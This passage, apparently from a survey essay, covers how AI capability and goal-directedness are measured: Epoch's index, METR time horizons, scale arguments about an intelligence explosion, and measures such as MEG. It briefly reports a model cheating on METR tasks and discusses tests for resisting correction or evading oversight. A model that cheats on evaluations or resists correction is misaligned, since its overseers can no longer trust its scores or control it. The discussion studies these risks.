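Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 percentage points to the score, so a system that masters all of them reaches 100%:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
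| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could keep learning from its experiences.

The totals depend on weighting the ten abilities equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for 5% each, it would score 48.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead, since a system could score 90% while being unable to store any memories. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

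Hendrycks and colleagues' definition specifies types of task, with examples, instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, since testers can always write new questions. It also leaves more to judgement, and they expect different graders to give different scores.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test that measures one property in people may measure a different one in a machine. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare people from different countries, so they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same property in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without this check nobody can treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's.

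The clearest failures come from questionnaires. Personality tests often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires, in which averages for the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The models tended to agree with both. A personality test described in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had good internal consistency in three models but did not reproduce the structure it has in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match how 17 models behaved in realistic tasks.

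These results do not carry over directly to tests of ability, because those tests have right answers and a model cannot score well by agreeing with everything. But a model can get the right answer by using a different ability from the one being tested. Repeating a list of digits after a delay tests a person's memory, but a model may still have the list in its input and only need to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Other examples are using a very long input in place of long-term memory, or an internet search in place of recall.

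Some direct evidence also weighs against assuming that abilities are structured in machines as they are in people. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to form four groups from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the statistical model with those groups gave impossible results. Beyond the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with subject knowledge. Their tests covered a small part of the theory, so this doesn't refute the ten-part definition, but it does mean that abilities that are distinct in people may not be distinct in machines. Justifying a separate 10% for each ability would therefore require evidence from machines.

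This definition therefore differs from Chollet's in more than the choice of threshold. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares both with Google DeepMind's scheme, which ranks systems by how well and how broadly they perform. He concludes that these "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing new models once they all score near the maximum, so models released a few years apart have often not been tested on any of the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe a way to compare such models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

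The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It predicts scores with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is also 1. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2, and 27% on the hard one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2.5. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. The old and new models are now on one scale, although they never took the same test. In practice the slopes are also unknown, and Ho and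 colleagues estimated slopes, difficulties and capabilities together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by ten while dividing the slopes by ten. If the logistic formula is right, the index is an interval scale, so a model that scores 150 cannot be called twice as capable as one that scores 75.

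Epoch AI's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting such scores by comparison with familiar models. For example, Astra's lead over GPT-5 is about 0.7 times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They concede that it is hard to say which tasks a further jump would make possible.

The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Ho and colleagues call this assumption false but useful. Their predictions fit most benchmarks reasonably well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information. Some benchmark scores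 come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon expresses ability in hours instead of points. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. With t for the task's length, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve:

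chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

A system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.6 has a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. A customer who needs success 80% of the time can trust it only with tasks of up to about 12 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system can reliably do an hour's work. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the system takes.

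METR's January 2026 table lists a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

METR's estimate for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Its June 2026 post gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate is higher when these attempts count as successes rather than failures. METR did not consider the figures robust.

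The right rule for scoring cheating depends on how the score will be used. Cheating should count as failure if the goal is working software. Someone testing whether a system could get around security controls has reason to study how it cheated, but a successful cheat does not show that the system could have done the long task without cheating.

### Why the scale matters for an intelligence explosion

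Rank order alone cannot show whether intelligence is growing exponentially. If four generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure, their scores double each time. Taking base-2 logarithms preserves the order of the scores but gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. If they had defined capability as e^C instead of C, and difficulty as e^D instead of D, and rewritten the logistic formula to match, capability would grow exponentially, by 73% a year. Every predicted score would be the same, so the scores can't be used to choose between the two versions.

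Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. In the data collected by Ho and colleagues, progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Counting each unit above the April 2024 level as half a unit would straighten the line without changing any model's rank. That choice would be contrived, because it would put an unexplained kink in the curve that relates capability to scores. The simplicity of the formula is therefore a reason to take the acceleration seriously, but a weaker one than a measurement would be. The detection method also gave false alarms 38% of the time when Ho and colleagues tried it on simulated data with no acceleration.

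The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), based his version of Good's argument on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The proportion depends on the scale. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each designs a successor with twice its own score, but when the same machines are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the ratio between successive scores falls from 2/1 to 3/2. Chalmers also gave a version that does not require defining or measuring general intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at designing AI systems, and a correlation between that capacity and the others people care about. Someone still has to choose a scale for the capacity and show that the correlation continues to hold.

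David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that growth is more likely to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. He cites computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But under the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a critic could measure progress by odds instead and call the same growth exponential. Thorstad's argument is stronger where it compares quantities with natural units, such as the number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate.

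Some questions have the same answer on every capability scale. If a system can design a better chip today but could not last year, rescaling its scores does not change when it gained that ability. People who worry about an intelligence explosion mostly want to know how many months will pass between one such advance and the next, which can be measured from the dates.

Task time partly avoids this problem because hours are on a ratio scale, so a rise from one hour to two is always a doubling. Ho and colleagues found a close fit between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). By their conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year. The claim of exponential growth is then about hours of human work, and METR can check it.

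Measuring in hours only partly solves the problem, because the hours measure the tasks and the relation between hours and ability is still unknown. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take a larger or smaller improvement in ability than going from 100 hours to 200. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR chooses, how skilled its human workers are, and what success rate it requires. A system that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, although its ability would still be finite.

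### Predictions outside the test

A score matters for a hazard warning only if it predicts something beyond the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why this is hard to establish. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, but an emerald first examined after that date should be green under the first description and blue under the second. Similarly, a high score on a legal test fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Only the first gives reason to expect good research memos, and more questions of the same kind cannot show which description is right.

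Zhu tested whether scores on some benchmarks in a leaderboard predict scores on others. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require an agent to use tools. Zhu removed each of these four in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. The small advantage of three factors depended on the statistical method and reversed with methods based on decision trees. These results are good evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. But every score came from the same leaderboard, and the eleven predictors always included the other three benchmarks that imitate paid work or tool use. Zhu says it remains open whether the scores predict performance in real professional tasks.

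Getting from a benchmark to real use takes several steps, and Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step may not support the whole argument. A benchmark might show that a model answers legal questions well, and a law firm might show that its lawyers catch most errors in AI-written memos. The two studies concern different systems and different kinds of output, so together they do not show that a product built on the model is safe to use. Companies advertised legal-research tools as free of invented answers because of how they had built them. When researchers later tested such tools, they found invented answers to more than 17% of queries.

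A system's time horizon on one kind of task may not predict its success at a dangerous one. Suppose METR finds that a system has a 16-hour horizon on software tasks, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert 16 hours. Suppose also that a security firm finds that breaking into a certain company would take an expert 16 hours. The system wouldn't necessarily have an even chance of breaking in. For example, the company can respond to an attack, while the software tasks may have had no opponent. The system might do worse than the horizon suggests, or better if it could make thousands of attempts at once.

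In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a heuristic for how losses accumulate in tests of AI agents. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users preserve 80% and the scoring preserves 75%, the result preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. The multiplication assumes that the losses are independent, and Caban could not measure the scoring factor for any of the benchmarks he examined. The individual failures are better documented. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks.

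The abilities that the batteries omit may matter more to the risk argument than how accurately the batteries measure the rest. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about self-replication, evading human oversight or developing AI without human help. Developers and governments run separate tests for some dangerous abilities. The batteries that Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer and Zhu analysed did not include such tests, so their results cannot show whether those abilities rise with the general factor.

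## Mathematical measures of goal-directedness

Premises 2 and 5 of the risk argument concern what a system will try to do, which capability scores don't measure. To test those premises, researchers would need a way to tell from the outside whether a system has a goal and how strongly it pursues that goal. Scientists began working on this problem before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

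### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, to this work. In the essay, they called an action purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the acting object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They applied the term "purposeful" only to objects that supply their own energy. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its hands don't move towards any final position, and neither is a gun, because someone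 can fire it at random.

The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning its distance from the goal controls what it does next. If it veers left of the target, signals from the target turn it to the right. If its corrections are too strong, it swings further off course each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the brain's cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They concluded that one analysis of behaviour could cover both machines and living things.

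They also admitted that their definition was vague and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept of purpose was too useful to give up. In Bridgman's terms, they had a concept without a procedure, because two observers could interpret the same movement differently and the definition gave no way to tell who was right.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions covered far too much. The 1943 essay counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that, on this definition, a perfectly still object behaves if other things move around it. The definition of purpose has a similar fault. A firework burns its own fuel and comes to rest in a hedge, which is a definite position relative to another object, so only the words "may be interpreted" prevent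 the hedge from being its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their essay.

Requiring negative feedback would exclude the firework, but it would also exclude behaviour most people would call purposeful. A dog that searches for a ball its owner only pretended to throw receives no signals from the ball. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim on the way.

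### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of goals on interpretation. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but either would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. On his view, people are justified in saying that a system has a goal when this helps them predict what it does.

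Whether a system has a goal can be treated as a question of how much better the goal predicts its behaviour than some alternative does. Researchers can measure that improvement once they have chosen the goal and the alternative. This test deals with Taylor's motionless object. A boulder's weight already predicts that it will stay where it is, so saying that it wants to stay there doesn't improve the prediction. Attributing a goal to a chess computer does help, because its opponent can predict that it will play good moves without knowing how it finds them.

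### Why every behaviour maximises something

Researchers usually represent a goal as a utility function. They typically justify this with coherence theorems, a group of results in decision theory. These theorems show that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

An agent with inconsistent preferences can spend money and gain nothing. Suppose Grace's system with circular preferences among fruits has an apple and will pay a penny to swap its fruit for one it prefers. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a pear and another to swap the pear for an orange. It swaps the orange for a banana, which it likes just as much, for free, then pays a third penny to swap the banana for an apple. It has spent three pence and has an apple again.

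Some writers on AI risk argued from this that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, will therefore maximise a utility function, and will therefore be goal-directed. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last step, because a utility function can depend on everything an agent does, not only on the results. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. Nobody would call this robot goal-directed, even though nobody can extract pennies from it.

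The same trick works for any behaviour. Suppose a robot makes two moves, each one step left or right. It has four possible sequences, and whichever it follows is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other three. Saying that the robot maximises some utility function therefore rules out none of the four sequences, which is called the triviality problem.

The claim that a robot maximizes a utility function becomes informative once the function is restricted. For example, if utility depends only on where the robot ends up, going left then right must have the same utility as going right then left, because both end at the starting point. If the robot always goes left then right, such a function can explain why it comes back, but not why it always goes left first.

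One main reply from defenders of the coherence argument is to count only simple utility functions. The twitching robot's function is about as complicated as a description of the robot's behaviour, so it explains nothing, while the short phrase "win at chess" accounts for thousands of moves. This is a good answer to the triviality problem, but defenders who use it can no longer claim that the theorems alone imply goal-directedness.

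The other reply, from Grace, is that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. But this applies only to a system that already has preferences about outcomes, and the twitching robot has none. To find out whether an AI has such preferences, researchers need a measure that restricts the utility function.

### Agents and devices

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues, including Shane Legg, proposed comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. The first is that the system is an agent that pursues some goal with occasional random mistakes, and the second is that it is a device that follows a rule without any goal. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each explanation, given the behaviour.

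In an invented example, a robot takes ten steps, choosing among four directions each time, and always takes the best step towards a charger. A device that moved at random would do this with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. An agent whose goal was to reach the charger, and which took the best step 92.5% of the time, would do it with probability 0.925¹⁰, or 0.46. If the charger is only one of 100 equally likely goals, the agent's probability must be divided by 100, but it is still about 4,800 times that of the random device.

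Now suppose all ten steps were due east. A device that always moves east would explain them perfectly. If there are four such devices, one for each direction and all equally likely, the device explanation is favored by more than 50 to 1. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by moving the charger to the west and running the robot again.

Orseau and colleagues dealt with the triviality problem by giving simpler utility functions a higher starting probability, as in Solomonoff induction. An elaborate function that fits one robot's every movement therefore starts with almost no probability. Simplicity still depends on the choice of reference machine, though less than in Legg and Hutter's formula, because the method only predicts behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small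 grid worlds.

Xu and Rivera wanted something easier to compute. They measure how much more likely a policy is to come from a process that optimises for a reward than from one that doesn't. One way to generate policies is to pick them at random. Another is to pick a random reward function and find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A stricter version gives rewards in only a few places, so that a good policy has to plan ahead. The measure is a ratio:

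G(policy) = P(policy | optimised for reward) ÷ P(policy | picked at random)

Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to estimate which process produced a policy. When policies from both processes are equally common in the training data, the ratio G can be calculated directly from the classifier's output. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the optimising process, G is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

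Xu and Rivera tested this in 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. They computed optimal policies for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the rest. The classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Optimal policies did this less often, and tended to move to states from which they could reach more of the other states. Xu and Rivera connect this pattern with theorems on power-seeking. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models.

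The method takes little computation, but the score depends on which reward functions the researchers sample. A robot told to stay wherever its owner puts it would follow its goal perfectly by always remaining in the same state. Its behaviour would still look like a product of chance, because few random reward functions favour staying put everywhere.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that an observer can predict its decisions better than chance by assuming it optimises that function.

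Their running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and goes left or right. To test whether it is trying to get the cheese, we need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave. A perfect cheese-seeker would always go toward the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can have the same goal, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because any further pattern would be an assumption that the goal does not justify. Entropy measures randomness, so the method is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

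The formula for a policy π and a utility function U is:

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the model policies just described, D is a decision, and m(D) is the probability the model gave to the option the agent chose, given what the agent had observed. The number of options is n, so 1/n is the probability a random guesser would give to that option. Σ sums over the decisions, E is the average over the agent's actual behavior, and "max" means using whichever model predicts best.

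For a single decision, each model policy chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β × the option's expected utility). β represents how reliably the agent chooses what it prefers. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.9, and let q be the probability that a model gives to the correct side. With logarithms to base 2, the score for that model is:

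0.9 × log₂(q) + 0.1 × log₂(1 − q) + 1

The final 1 comes from subtracting log₂(1/2). A model with q = 0.8 scores 0.478, and an overconfident one with q = 0.99 scores 0.323. The best model has q = 0.9:

MEG = 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) + 1 = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that finds it half the time scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which multiplies every figure by 0.693. In their example, a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 on their scale, or 0.28 bits.

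MEG measures how much a given goal helps predict behaviour, which is narrower than predictability in general. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. Its MEG towards the cheese is zero because no hypothesis about wanting cheese predicts its choices better than a coin flip.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.531 bits, because a negative β describes it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a mouse is unlikely to be avoiding the cheese by accident. They add that anyone who prefers to call it negatively goal-directed can put a minus sign on the score. Leike and Hutter's reward-avoiding "twin sister" of AIXI would also count as strongly goal-directed under this measure.

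MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties a sensible measure should have. Multiplying every utility by ten or adding a constant leaves MEG unchanged, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. The score ranges from zero, for random choices, to a maximum that depends on the number of decisions and options. It is also zero for any outcome the agent cannot affect.

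MEG has a true zero and a natural unit, unlike Epoch's index of capabilities. But its total grows with the number of decisions, so it can mislead when tasks differ in length. An agent that gets 60% of 100 two-way choices right scores 2.9 bits, while one that gets both of two such choices right scores only 2. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. The first agent's higher score fits that interpretation, because 100 choices that are right slightly more often than chance are stronger evidence than two correct ones, but it does not show that the first agent pursues the goal more strongly.

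### When nobody knows the goal

A regulator often won't know what goal a system might have. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a recommendation program of influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. In such cases they compute MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest result.

The tester defines the class of utility functions by choosing target variables, the features of the world that the system's utility might depend on. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions, because the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

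MEG avoids the triviality problem this way only if the tester leaves the system's own actions out of the target variables. If the two-move robot's utility can depend on its moves, a robot that always goes left-then-right scores 2 bits, the maximum. If utility can depend only on its final position, the best model must give right-then-left the same probability as left-then-right, so the robot scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

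They also prove a theorem about intermediate steps. Suppose a delivery driver can affect whether a parcel arrives on Friday only through where the van is on Thursday night. The driver must then be at least as goal-directed towards the van's position as towards the parcel's arrival. A tester can therefore look for signs of a distant goal without waiting to see whether it is achieved. But the tester cannot tell from the score whether the driver cares about the parcel or just likes parking in that spot. Premise 5 of the risk argument depends on this distinction, because it concerns things that agents with different final goals would all pursue as means.

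### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their method in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind pushes it one extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They measured MEG towards these rewards, and also towards the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour among those a small neural network could find.

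In one experiment, the agent chose a growing share of its moves at random. When 10% of its moves were random, its MEG was 2.4 towards the true reward and 26.1 towards the best function the network found. At 50%, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero.

They expected the decline, but the gap at 10% is large for an agent that still made the best move at least nine times in ten. A likely explanation is that this agent stepped at random as often next to the cliff as anywhere else, while the model policies for the true reward make serious mistakes rarely and harmless ones often. If so, a system can have the goal and still score low because its errors differ from those the model predicts.

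In the other experiment, the agent always played optimally, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four:

| Goal squares | MEG towards the true reward | MEG towards the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They report that MEG towards the true reward falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies succeed and so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score falls up to three goal squares, then rises slightly at four. The other column stays high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

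In the top row, the network's average was 34.3, against 37.8 for the true reward. If the network can represent the true reward, the best possible function must predict at least as well as that reward. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound.

Measuring MEG requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and may take too much computation for large systems. A more serious limit for the risk argument is that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the tester observes. Premise 5 is about what a system does when someone tries to stop it, so if nobody tries during the test, the score provides no evidence about that. An earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues counts a system as an agent only if it adapts when the workings of its environment change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that similar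 interventions might separate goals a system really has from those that happen to fit its behaviour in one setting, but they leave this to future work.

### Whether such a measure can be objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a system fits the model the researcher chose for it.

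Rajcic and Søgaard begin with awkward cases for the formula. In one, there is no cheese, so every policy does equally well and a mouse hunting for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They say that this makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but the shared score is zero, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence. The case shows that MEG can miss a real search, as the 1943 definition misses the dog's search for a ball that nobody threw, but it doesn't show that the measure is subjective.

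Their argument about how precisely to describe a goal is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to keep other mice from having it. These goals all predict the same behaviour when there is only one mouse and one piece of cheese. An experimenter can separate some of them by offering cream cheese or adding a rival, but other descriptions will always fit every test so far. Goodman's "grue" emeralds raise the same difficulty for a benchmark score.

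MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't allow loops in the causal diagram, and adding a second mouse can create one. If the mice compete and move at the same time, each one's best move depends on the other's. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the analyst has to assume in advance whether the mice are rivals or partners, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A quantity that is hard to compute can still be objective, but the limitation matters in practice because AI systems deal with people and with other AI systems.

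One way to try to avoid these choices is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its numerical settings. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can implement the same goal in many different ways. The evidence for this is weak, because two networks can compute exactly the same thing with their internal parts in a different order, so a classifier that reads the raw settings may fail where a better method would succeed. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, which is very different from pursuing a goal over time.

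The objectivity argument therefore rests mainly on the fact that the score depends on how the researcher describes the system. Many measurements in physics also depend on a choice of description. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, their speed is 5 km/h measured from the carriage and 105 km/h measured from the ground.

Entropy in physics is a closer comparison, since the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the maximum-entropy principle in a 1957 paper on statistical mechanics. Suppose a partition separates half a mole of one gas from half a mole of another at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, the gases mix and the entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin. If both sides contain the same gas, the entropy does not rise. Now suppose the gases are two forms of one substance that a chemist cannot tell apart. She will calculate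 no increase, and she will correctly predict how much work she can get from the gas. A colleague with a membrane that lets only one form through could get work from the mixing, and would have to count the increase. Their figures differ because they describe the gas with different variables, but physicists do not conclude from this that entropy is a matter of opinion.

Dependence on a model does not disqualify a measure. Two researchers who agree on the environment, the decisions and the utility function will calculate the same MEG, just as two observers on the platform will measure the same speed for the passenger. Dennett thought there was an objective fact about whether the intentional stance successfully predicts a system's behavior, even though someone has to adopt the stance to find out.

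Physicists can convert between descriptions, for example by adding the train's speed to the passenger's, and they have experiments, such as the one with the membrane, that show when a description leaves out something that matters. Researchers on goal-directedness mostly lack both. Nobody has a general rule for converting a robot's MEG towards its final position into its MEG towards something else, although the theorem about the delivery driver gives an inequality in some cases. A tester who leaves out the variable that a system's goal concerns may get a low score, with no sign that anything is missing. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

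Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. This avoids naming a goal in advance, but researchers still have to decide what to simulate and which behaviour to worry about.

The choice of variables is less arbitrary for a hazard warning than in general, because they can be chosen to match the harm. A toxicologist worried about liver damage examines livers. Similarly, someone worried that an AI system will resist correction can ask how well its decisions fit the goal of staying switched on, or of blocking its operators' access to the server, an example from Rajcic and Søgaard. Developers and regulators can observe both events.

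Even a reliable score for such a goal would not measure how dangerous the system is. A good thermostat chooses correctly between heating and not heating almost every time, so it scores close to the maximum for each decision. Grace's imaginary system that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees might score no higher per decision for the same goal. The difference in danger comes from the range of actions each system can take and what else those actions affect, and MEG towards the temperature measures neither.

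## Testing language models for goals

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure, MEG, only on a small program in a grid world. Language models are harder to test because a model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may have it and not use it, and MEG is low in both cases. To learn how strongly a model pursues a goal, researchers have to find out separately what it can do.

### Ability and effort in a block-building task

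Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (achieved − random) ÷ (attainable − random)

"Achieved" is the model's average score on a task, "random" is the average score from choosing actions at random, and "attainable" is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. If the random score is 2, the attainable score is 10 and the model achieves 6, its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.5. A weaker model that achieves its attainable score of 6 has a goal-directedness of 1, although both models do equally well at the task.

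Estimating the attainable score is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 readings cuts the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers took the errors it made there, simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size, and used the average height of the resulting towers as the attainable score.

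A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third required the model to build those towers while the simulation sometimes replaced its move with a random one or interrupted it with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurement.

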